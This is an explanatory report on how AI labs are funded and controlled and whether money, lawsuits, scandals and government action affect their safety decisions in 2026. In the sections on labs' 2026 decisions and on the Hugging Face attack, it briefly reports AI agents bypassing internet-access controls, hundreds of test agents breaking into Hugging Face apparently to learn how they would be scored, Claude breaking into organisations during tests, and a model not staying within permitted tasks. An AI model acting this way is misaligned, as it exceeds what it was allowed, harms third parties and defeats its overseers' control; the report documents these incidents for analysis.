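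Public investors have few other remedies. SpaceX's rules send some disputes to private arbitration and limit where shareholders can bring claims, CNA reported. SpaceX also has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. The other shareholders couldn't outvote Musk if he decided to stop training Grok or to keep spending on it.

A merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, would spread the cost further. In October 2026 SpaceX and Tesla set up committees of independent directors to study it, and at the end of November the Wall Street Journal reported that the companies could agree on a deal by year-end, according to Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*. Musk has said he can't take part in the committees' talks because of his conflict of interest.

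Tesla's shareholders would have more say over a merger than SpaceX's. Holders of at least half of all Tesla shares, not just half of those voted, would have to approve it, so not voting would count as a "no", according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). But they would vote only once, and after the merger they would help pay for Grok without a separate vote on its budget.

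### DeepSeek, Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade shares. In 2021 High-Flyer spent about 1 billion yuan, then roughly $155 million, on a computing cluster with around 10,000 Nvidia chips. High-Flyer's co-founder Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer funded the lab in its first years, without outside investors.

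Liang controls both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, so he has the final say. In 2024 he said his problem was the US ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not money. But a hedge fund is an unsteady source of funding, because its income depends on how well it trades. At the end of 2021, High-Flyer apologised to its investors for heavy losses. A few years of such losses could shrink DeepSeek's budget even if demand for its models kept growing.

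Mistral, in France, is a stand-alone lab like OpenAI but far smaller. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion of this and received about 11 percent of the shares. Without ASML, Mistral would have had to raise three-quarters of the round from other investors. European governments and companies that want an alternative to American AI might help it in a bad year, though none is obliged to.

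The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together they raised about $1.2 billion, slightly less than Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX every month. Both badly needed the money. Zhipu, for example, lost about 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 12 times its revenue. Being listed lets them sell more shares quickly while investors are enthusiastic, but if the share price collapses, they have neither a parent company to fund them nor cash reserves as large as Anthropic's. These smaller labs can train models for much less than OpenAI spends, so they also need fewer willing investors.

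### How much does a parent protect a lab?

The threat a parent company protects a lab from best is pressure from lenders. SpaceX's takeover ended xAI's dependence on expensive loans within weeks. DeepMind never had to repay the £1.1 billion it owed its parent, and a stand-alone lab could not expect a bank to forgive a debt like that.

A parent gives less protection against shareholders, who can sell the parent's shares if they dislike what it spends on AI. Zuckerberg gave in to Meta's shareholders in 2022, even though they couldn't outvote him. Investors' goodwill matters more now because, as the European Central Bank noted, most of the largest cloud companies spend more cash than they generate.

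A crash in AI shares would also hit the parents and the stand-alone labs together. Alphabet owns a large stake in Anthropic, and SpaceX rents computers to Anthropic. Alphabet could probably absorb the loss and keep paying for DeepMind, because companies would still advertise on its search engine. SpaceX would still have Starlink's profits, but in 2025 these covered only about a third of its AI capital spending.

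A lab with a parent also has only one funder. When Nvidia scaled back its plans to invest in OpenAI, OpenAI could ask Amazon and SoftBank for more. DeepMind's managers can't sell shares to SoftBank if Alphabet cuts their budget. Staff could quit and start a new company, but they couldn't take the models and computers with them.

A lab's exposure therefore depends less on whether it has a parent than on how much spare money its funder has and how much that funder needs the lab. On both counts, DeepMind looks safer than any stand-alone lab. xAI is safer than it was alone, but probably more exposed than Anthropic, which has more cash and sells far more of its own AI. The table's ratings are rough judgements based on each lab's funding and control.

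| Lab | Exposure to lenders | Exposure to shareholders | Exposure to one person's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Low: Alphabet's profits pay | Low to medium: they can sell Alphabet's shares | Medium: two founders hold most votes, but have to agree |
| Meta's AI group | Low: advertising pays, with some bonds | Medium: a share-price fall led to cuts in 2022 | High: Zuckerberg |
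| xAI, inside SpaceX | Medium: long-term bonds, but SpaceX needs more cash | Medium to high: they may have to fund more data centres | Very high: Musk |
| DeepSeek | Low: High-Flyer has paid | Low: no outside investors in its first years | Very high: Liang |
| Mistral | Low to medium: mostly equity so far | High: it needs new funding rounds | Medium: a few founders lead it, and one investor supplied most of the last known round |
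| Zhipu and MiniMax | Low to medium: mostly equity so far | High: large losses and a daily share price | Medium: founders lead both |
| Anthropic | Low for now: large cash reserves, but its suppliers borrow heavily | Medium: it can wait several years before selling more shares | Low: at least four founders must agree, and a trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | High: it needs others to borrow or give guarantees for its data centres | High: its cash lasts one to three years | Low: the Foundation's board decides together |

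## Does the need for money change decisions about safety?

A lab that needs money has reasons to keep going when waiting would be safer, but the public decisions of 2026 don't show how often those reasons change what labs do. OpenAI halted some of its training twice and shelved a new model while it was seeking billions of dollars from investors. Anthropic, whose finances are stronger, weakened a safety pledge in February and postponed a training run in November.

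Funders can influence a lab without giving it an order. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, loses $10 million a month and has $60 million left. It plans to release a new model in three months and to raise $300 million the month after, by selling 20 million shares at $15. Its safety team then asks for three more months of testing. With that delay, the cash would run out just as the model came out, so Larkfield would have to find investors before the release. Without a new model to show them, it might get only $10 a share and have to sell 30 million shares. Larkfield's managers can foresee this and may refuse the extra tests before any investor hears of them.

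If Larkfield had $600 million, the same delay would cost it only three months of the new model's sales, perhaps $15 million, and it could raise money later. A lab with more cash therefore loses less money by being cautious. Rules that stop investors from replacing the managers also make caution easier, because the managers can accept a lower share price without losing their jobs.

Anthropic warned investors that slow growth could strain its cash and lead to defaults, because its revenue depends largely on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said the company's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", Hindustan Times reported. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* notes that the listing should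 also make Anthropic less reliant on Google and Amazon.

### What did the labs decide in 2026?

| Date | Decision | Known cost | Funding at the time | Trigger or stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 24 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | None directly | $65 billion round three months later | It won't stop alone without a significant lead |
| August | OpenAI halts some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned run until August 28 | Lost training time | IPO preparations, and $10 billion due from SoftBank on October 1 | The Hugging Face attack |
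| August | Anthropic reports pausing higher-risk training for several weeks | Not public | IPO preparations | Better alignment and security |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Not public | Seeking at least $30 billion | An agent got around internet restrictions |
| September 28 | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of the new model | Seeking at least $30 billion | The model didn't reliably stay within its permitted tasks |
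| November 30 | Anthropic announces that it has postponed its next model's training from November to January | At least six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved | $104.8 billion raised that month | A higher safety standard, with no incident |

Anthropic's February decision to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy looks most like a lab giving way to commercial pressure. The policy, first published in 2023, ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous its abilities are. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

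Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without detailed tests for those warning signs, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

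The February condition concerns rivals, not investors, but the two are hard to separate because a lab that falls behind loses customers and then finds it harder to raise money. Mowshowitz partly blamed Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on models that compared badly with OpenAI's. But even a lab with unlimited money could refuse to stop alone, because its pause would do little for safety if less careful rivals carried on.

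OpenAI's decisions are the best evidence that a lab in need of money doesn't always choose speed over safety. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for models it was preparing to release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In late September it began a broader pause after an agent in a training run bypassed controls on internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The second pause covered training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools.

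KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. A day after the shelving became public, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). If fundraising had driven the decision as the Larkfield example suggests, OpenAI would have released the model just before meeting investors.

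Shelving the model may still have been the better choice financially. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a strong new product to sell. Another break-in by its agents during the fundraising could have cost it more than a few months of sales would have brought in. OpenAI later raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was lower than it wanted. Shelving the model may have contributed to that, but so may the news in October that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $20 billion lower than earlier reports had suggested.

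Anthropic's summer pause is harder to interpret. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped using some riskier training tasks for several weeks. It had confidentially submitted its draft IPO filing on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), so it slowed some work while preparing to sell shares. But it had also disclosed in July that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests, and it had good commercial reasons to deal with that problem before publishing a long list of its risks.

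### The postponement after the listing

Anthropic's chief executive confirmed the November postponement. Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Nolan reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Ortutay reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

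Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The delay probably costs Anthropic little compared with its cash. Its revenue grew by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. If growth continued at that pace and depended entirely on new models, a six-week delay would reduce sales by roughly $2.5 billion a quarter. That is about 1 percent of the $237 billion Anthropic had after its share sales in November.

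Anthropic also has to pay for compute while it waits. Its payments to SpaceX, for example, should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December under expanded agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But if Anthropic postpones a training run, it can use much of its capacity to serve customers. It was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it bought extra at high prices, so a delay might even save it money for a few months. The larger risk is that a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

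Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement of the delay, having fallen below their $83 IPO price the week before. At a price near $83, that rise would add about $105 billion to the company's fully diluted valuation. Investors may have been reacting to something other than the delay, because Nolan reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend.

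Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei said the company may lengthen it. He recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributed the difference to pressure from investors who want new models quickly. That is plausible, but fear of losing ground to OpenAI would shorten the wait in the same way, even at a lab that no longer needed to raise money.

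### Why don't these decisions settle the question?

The decisions of 2026 are far from a clean test of whether the need for money affects safety, which would compare two labs with equally risky models and very different finances. OpenAI stopped training after its agents had attacked another company and got around its controls, but a much richer lab might have stopped for the same reasons. OpenAI also paused more visibly than Anthropic, but perhaps only because it had more serious incidents.

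Comparing Anthropic's decisions in February and November doesn't show whether money affected them either. Anthropic had far less money in February, so the decisions are consistent with money making caution easier. But by November its models were also more capable, and public criticism of it had grown. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the listing more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Training was due to start in November anyway, so Anthropic may have decided on the delay before it received the IPO money.

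The public record also omits the decisions that would matter most. If Larkfield's managers reject the extra tests to protect their funding, they don't announce it. Outsiders see the pauses that happened but rarely learn about those that staff proposed and managers refused. The labs' announcements could therefore make financial pressure look weaker than it is.

Even a sincere safety announcement can help a company raise money. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes reactions to Amodei's September essay that ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the IPO to calling it a proposal far too weak for the danger. Knowing whether Amodei was sincere wouldn't settle the disagreement, because he could believe every word and still know that the essay would reassure customers and investors.

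### Will Anthropic slow down alone?

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe, and he did not make this conditional on what rivals do. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus three weeks earlier and concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own, but would slow down further only if the whole industry did.

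In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but treated limits on the pace of progress as something for companies and governments to coordinate. He argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

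Anthropic has since gone further than Mowshowitz expected by unilaterally postponing its training and introducing the 14-day wait. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart, but Anthropic can probably wait that long without losing its place among them. The real test of the pledge would come if Anthropic needed a year to make a model safe and OpenAI didn't stop.

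The pledge also leaves Anthropic to decide how much confidence is enough. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei hadn't explained why Anthropic would realize this in time. Money could affect that judgement without anyone breaking a promise, because managers who badly need a new model may find weaker evidence of its safety convincing.

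Anthropic was much more guarded in its prospectus, where it said it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz took from the prospectus that Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, and expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei now wants to slow the use of AI to build better AI. However, NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic warned investors it might delay or abandon opportunities when doing so benefits the public, even at investors' expense in the near term.

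The law partly explains the difference in tone. Companies fill a prospectus with warnings because investors can sue over misleading statements in it, so the document isn't a reliable guide to what they intend. But the warnings give Anthropic room to act either way. An investor who loses money through a long pause can't easily claim that the company hid the possibility, and one who bought shares because of Anthropic's mission received no guarantee that the mission would succeed.

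### Could shareholders stop a pause, or force one?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit business. Their directors must weigh the public interest alongside profit, and Delaware law lets them decide how to balance the two. An ordinary company's directors have less freedom. In 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a lawsuit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, who argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm it did to the rest of the economy because its investors also owned shares in other companies. The court held that the directors owed their duty to shareholders as owners of Meta, not of other companies. A conventional AI company could still pause development, but its directors would need to explain why that was good for the company in the long run, for example because it avoided a ruinous accident. Directors of a public benefit corporation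 could also cite the harm a pause would prevent to everyone else.

Suppose Anthropic delays a model for a year, and a hedge fund sues the directors for ignoring the fund's financial interests. Because Anthropic is listed, the fund needs only $2 million worth of shares to sue, either alone or combined with other shareholders' holdings. The threshold depends on shares rather than votes, so Amazon or Google could apparently sue even though their Class N shares don't normally carry votes.

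The fund could easily sue, but it would struggle to win. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were well informed, had no conflicting interest and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflicting interest. Anthropic's directors would presumably show the court their test results and explain the danger. OpenAI's directors would have an even stronger defence because of its mission-only rule for safety decisions.

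The same protection makes it hard to force a pause. A shareholder who thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model could not win just by showing that waiting was wiser. The case would be strongest if the directors had never looked at the safety evidence, or had ignored a clear warning from their own staff, because they could hardly claim to be well informed. Even so, a court might not act before the release.

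People without shares, including customers and anyone the model might harm, can't bring this kind of lawsuit. They can sue under ordinary liability law after they are harmed, and Amodei says new AI laws shouldn't weaken that right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably can't bring one either, since its single share has no financial value. It would have to act through the directors it elects. Delaware law therefore lets a lab put safety ahead of profit but leaves the choice almost entirely to the people running the lab.

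### Does money wear down a safety mission?

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way a company can lose its principles, which they called "amoral drift". Suppose a factory could earn more by polluting a river, but most of its shareholders would rather it didn't. A buyer who plans to pollute offers slightly more than the current share price. Each small shareholder reasons that selling a few shares won't decide the outcome, so each accepts the offer, and the buyer gets the factory.

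*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, applied the idea to AI companies with public missions. The takeover version doesn't threaten Anthropic now, because nobody can outvote the founders by buying shares. But the same reasoning applies to anyone who can leave. One engineer who joins a faster-moving rival, or one fund that sells its shares, barely affects Anthropic. If thousands do so, the founders have to choose between their principles and staying among the leading labs. OpenAI's board faced a similar choice in November 2023, when almost all the company's staff threatened to quit.

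Other academics have asked what would keep Anthropic committed to its mission. Gadinis (2026) argued in *Berkeley Law professor* that the mission "needs machinery". In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it clearly conflicts with profit. David Hsu, a professor at Wharton, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

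Anthropic's record includes evidence on both sides. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, listed signs of drift, including the February policy change, huge compute deals and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on models that Anthropic uses internally. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz, who presented both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these choices were costly but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

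One reply to the erosion argument is that investors may come to want safety. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, a 2026 commentary in The Korea Times, argued that shareholders have good reason to insist on control of the AI agents that now do much of Anthropic's work. It proposed rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of listed companies to assess their companies' financial controls and requires many of those companies to have an independent auditor check them. AI companies would do the same for their most important safety controls.

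Investors' interest in safety has limits, though. Anthropic warned that a serious accident at any lab could lead to a public backlash against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If Anthropic spends billions of dollars to prevent such an accident, its shareholders bear the full cost, but its rivals and the public share the benefit. Shareholders would therefore tend to want less caution than the public does, even if they fully understood the danger. Rules that applied to every lab would reduce this problem because no lab would fall behind by following them.

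Amodei replies that competition can also encourage safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies often become more interested in the practice. But this works best if Anthropic is the leading lab, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence on other labs is not worth the faster pace if Anthropic's own standards are too low.

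Outside evaluators could become part of the system that Gadinis wants. Anthropic has given six external researchers employee-level access, The Korea Times reported, and OpenAI has promised similar access. Mowshowitz says the labs are giving evaluators less access than they promised because they also want to protect their trade secrets. If he is right, commercial interests began to limit this safeguard within about three months of Amodei proposing it.

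## Can a scandal, a boycott or a government dispute cut off a lab's money?

A government can stop part of a lab's income within days. Scandals and boycotts usually work more slowly, and in 2026 none of them visibly reduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue or kept either company from raising money. Anthropic came closest to serious trouble in late February, when the Pentagon tried to make every military contractor stop doing business with it, but the company raised $65 billion from investors three months later.

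### How does a bad reputation become a loss of money?

The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| What happens | How soon the lab loses money | What limits the damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government orders a model off the market | Days | A court or a change of policy can reverse the order |
| Customers who pay by use cut back | Days to weeks | They have to move their work to another model |
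| Customers with contracts leave | Months, though talks on new contracts can stop at once | The contract has to run out first |
| A cloud partner stops selling the model | Weeks to months | Customers can buy through another cloud or directly |
| A supplier withdraws computing capacity | Months to years | Long contracts bind the supplier too |
| Staff resign | Days in a mass walkout, months otherwise | Many staff would give up shares by leaving |
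| Regulators investigate or victims sue | Months to years | The lab can appeal or settle |
| Investors pay less for shares | At once on a stock exchange, otherwise at the next funding round | A lab with plenty of cash can wait |

Anthropic is especially exposed to customers cutting back, because most of them pay by use and many have no long-term contract.

But a business that has built Claude into its daily work can't easily drop it overnight. Zapier, which sells automation software, polled 500 US executives and found that 47 percent of companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The poll didn't measure how companies react to a scandal, but companies that dependent are unlikely to leave within a week of one. They do have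 a reason to sign up a second supplier, which would make leaving much easier.

### What would losing one large customer cost?

In 2025, two customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue, ITPro reported. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10 percent, and the five largest together supplied about a quarter.

An average member of that group therefore supplied about 5 percent of $33.2 billion, or $1.7 billion in nine months. That is about $2.2 billion a year, or $3.4 billion at the third quarter's faster pace. A customer at the 10 percent mark would supply twice as much.

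Anthropic could absorb the loss of any one of them. Even $3.4 billion is less than 2 percent of the $237 billion it had after its IPO, and it was so short of computing power in the third quarter that it could probably have sold the freed capacity to others. If all five left, it would lose about $17 billion a year, but they would probably leave together only for a shared reason, such as a government order.

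Losing a cloud partner would cost Anthropic more. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together bring in 48 percent of its revenue. If their shares are equal, each accounts for about $11 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. Many of the lost partner's customers could buy Claude elsewhere, so Anthropic would probably lose only part of that revenue for good.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

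Anthropic's contracts barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal weapons that act without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the limits. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

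The government's own business was a small part of what Anthropic could lose. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and government agencies supply less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. But Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Many large companies sell to the military, and each would have had to choose between those sales and using Claude.

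Customers reacted before any court had ruled. When Anthropic sued on March 9, its executives said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* (2026), they also reported these losses and likely losses:

- more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts
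- about $180 million in disrupted negotiations with financial institutions
- more than $100 million in expected sales, after a partner switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration
- a $15 million contract on hold, and a $10 million contract cut to $5 million

Anthropic's lawyer told the court that a pharmaceutical company had also asked to shorten its contract by ten months (Business Standard, *Anthropic tells judge billions of dollars at stake*, 2026).

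The amounts on the list add up to about $450 million, but they mix yearly revenue with the full value of contracts and sales Anthropic only hoped to make. Anthropic's finance chief estimated the possible harm to 2026 revenue at hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. The company had a reason to estimate high because it had to persuade the judge that waiting would cause serious harm. The halved contract is better evidence because that customer named the dispute as its reason.

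Some investors pressed Anthropic to calm the dispute, fearing it would scare off business customers, who supplied about 80 percent of its revenue, according to The News International's *AI rivalry*. The large partners mostly took Anthropic's side. A trade group that includes Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic's rival OpenAI objected to using such a designation in a contract dispute, and Microsoft asked the court to block the government's measures.

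The judge, Rita Lin, did so provisionally on March 26. On August 27 she struck down the designation, ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had relied on a claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivering them, but later abandoned it, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Her ruling doesn't oblige any agency to buy Claude.

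On September 25, Anthropic lost a separate case over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk under a different rule. An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Boston 25 News' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its own systems and ban it from defence work. Contractors can still use Claude for their other business, which accounts for nearly all the money.

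| Date in 2026 | What happened | Anthropic's annual revenue pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-February | The dispute hasn't yet broken out in public | About $14 billion |
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth act against Anthropic | |
| Early March | Customers and investors voice doubts | About $19 billion |
| March 26 | A judge provisionally blocks the measures | |
| May | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | $47 billion |
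| August 27 | The judge strikes down the first designation | |
| September 25 | An appeals court upholds the second one | $68 billion in the third quarter |

Anthropic's executives warned in March that the blacklisting could undermine investors' confidence and make money more expensive to raise. There was no sign of either in the May round, although some of the rise in Anthropic's valuation since September 2025 probably came before the dispute.

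The blacklisting may still have hurt Anthropic. Demand for Claude Code, its coding assistant, was already growing fast, and the company might have grown faster without the dispute. The judge also stepped in after four weeks, before most contractors would have had to cut ties. A year-long ban on all business with military contractors could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, as it claimed. The episode shows only that such a threat, if a court stops it quickly, does little damage to a lab whose product is in great demand.

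### The June export order

A second government dispute stopped sales much more abruptly. In June the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Jan Karstens, a technology executive interviewed by ITPro, said Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using the models and could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. He said teams that had planned for losing a supplier "barely noticed", while the others had to scramble.

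David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) in mid-June that he expected Anthropic and the government to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. The government didn't lift the restrictions until late June. Anthropic's revenue still rose to $11.6 billion that quarter, from about $4.7 billion the quarter before, so the interruption was too short to show in the totals.

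A longer ban would be more serious. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, Reuters reported. If that share is about the same now, foreign customers bring in roughly $23 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. A lasting ban on two models would threaten only part of that, but Linthicum also thought such orders could push foreign customers towards other suppliers. That shift would be slow and could continue after the government withdrew the order.

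### What did Anthropic tell investors about politics?

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could cause it to be "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to an Axios story quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). That passage doesn't name Trump or his administration. Axios read the filing as a sign that Anthropic didn't plan to change its behaviour.

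The risks listed in Anthropic's IPO filing include "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic fears investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, which relayed a Politico report. Such visa decisions could make a lab that recruits worldwide lose researchers even if none of them resigned.

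Companies that sell to governments routinely warn about political risk. SpaceX, for example, told investors that it could lose business if its relations with US agencies worsened. Anthropic warns more broadly that the government's opinion of it could also influence commercial customers and partners, and the events of March support this claim.

A reader could still easily overlook the passage, because the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). A list that long gives little indication of which dangers are likely. The political warning deserves more attention than most, though, since the government had already acted against Anthropic twice that year. Investors had the chance to read it and still paid $83 a share, more than Anthropic had first asked for.

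Relations with the White House weren't entirely bad either. Amodei had dinner with Trump in late September, a few days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents a week later. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

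This was very bad publicity for a company that sells AI agents, yet OpenAI's revenue grew by about half that quarter, to $10 billion. The attack came early in the quarter, so customers had more than two months to react. Nvidia still announced its $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus in August, though the chips it will sell there presumably mattered more to it than the attack. OpenAI also found investors in the autumn at a much higher valuation than in March, though lower than it wanted.

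Customers shocked by the attack had no obviously safer lab to switch to. Anthropic disclosed in the same month that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic's growth also slowed that quarter, so there is no sign of a mass move to it from OpenAI.

OpenAI's run rate then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. This may have had causes other than the attack, since OpenAI had shelved the model it planned to release in October, and the press had just learned that its revenue was lower than earlier reports had suggested. The attack may still have contributed indirectly. It was one of the reasons OpenAI paused some of its training, and a lab that slows down after an accident can lose sales even if no customer leaves in protest.

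In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, Axios reported. At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, including Anthropic. According to Axios, the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, so the break-in can't have been the original reason. At first, inquiries like these bring little more than lawyers' fees and demands on managers' time. They become expensive if they end in fines or in an order that limits what the lab may sell.

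### Did people stop paying for ChatGPT?

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the same day the government moved against Anthropic. This gave people who wanted to boycott ChatGPT an occasion to do so, and Claude was an obvious replacement. By March 2, Claude had passed ChatGPT to become the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store.

There appears to be no reliable public count of how many people stopped paying for ChatGPT. The download ranking shows that many people tried Claude, but someone can install Claude and keep paying for ChatGPT, and some of the new users had probably just heard of Claude on the news. Pledges to cancel aren't good evidence either, because nobody checks whether the person had a subscription or ended it.

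OpenAI's total revenue shows no sign of a large boycott. It was roughly $6.7 billion in the second quarter, about twice the quarterly average for 2025. Growth that fast could easily hide a small boycott. If one million subscribers who each pay $20 a month left for good, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or about half a percent of its $50 billion run rate. To cut that run rate by a tenth, campaigners would need almost 21 million such subscribers to leave, about a fifth of everyone who pays for ChatGPT.

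Most of OpenAI's users don't pay. If they boycotted it, OpenAI would have a smaller audience for its ads and fewer people who might subscribe later, but it would also save the compute used to answer their questions.

OpenAI also disputed customers' reason for leaving. Connie LaRossa, who works on its national security policy, said in March that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were the same as Anthropic's, and that OpenAI was trying to get the designation lifted. A boycott works better when customers can see a clear difference between the two products, but few could have compared the contracts.

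### Why is the effect of a scandal so hard to measure?

Economists often estimate the effect of news on a company with an event study, which compares its share price after the news with what the wider market's movement would have predicted. If a lab's shares fell 8 percent on the day of a scandal and similar companies' shares fell 3 percent, the scandal's estimated effect would be a drop of about 5 percentage points. Economists couldn't use this method on Anthropic or OpenAI for any of these events, because neither company was listed at the time. Investors set a new price for a private company only every few months, and by then many other things have changed.

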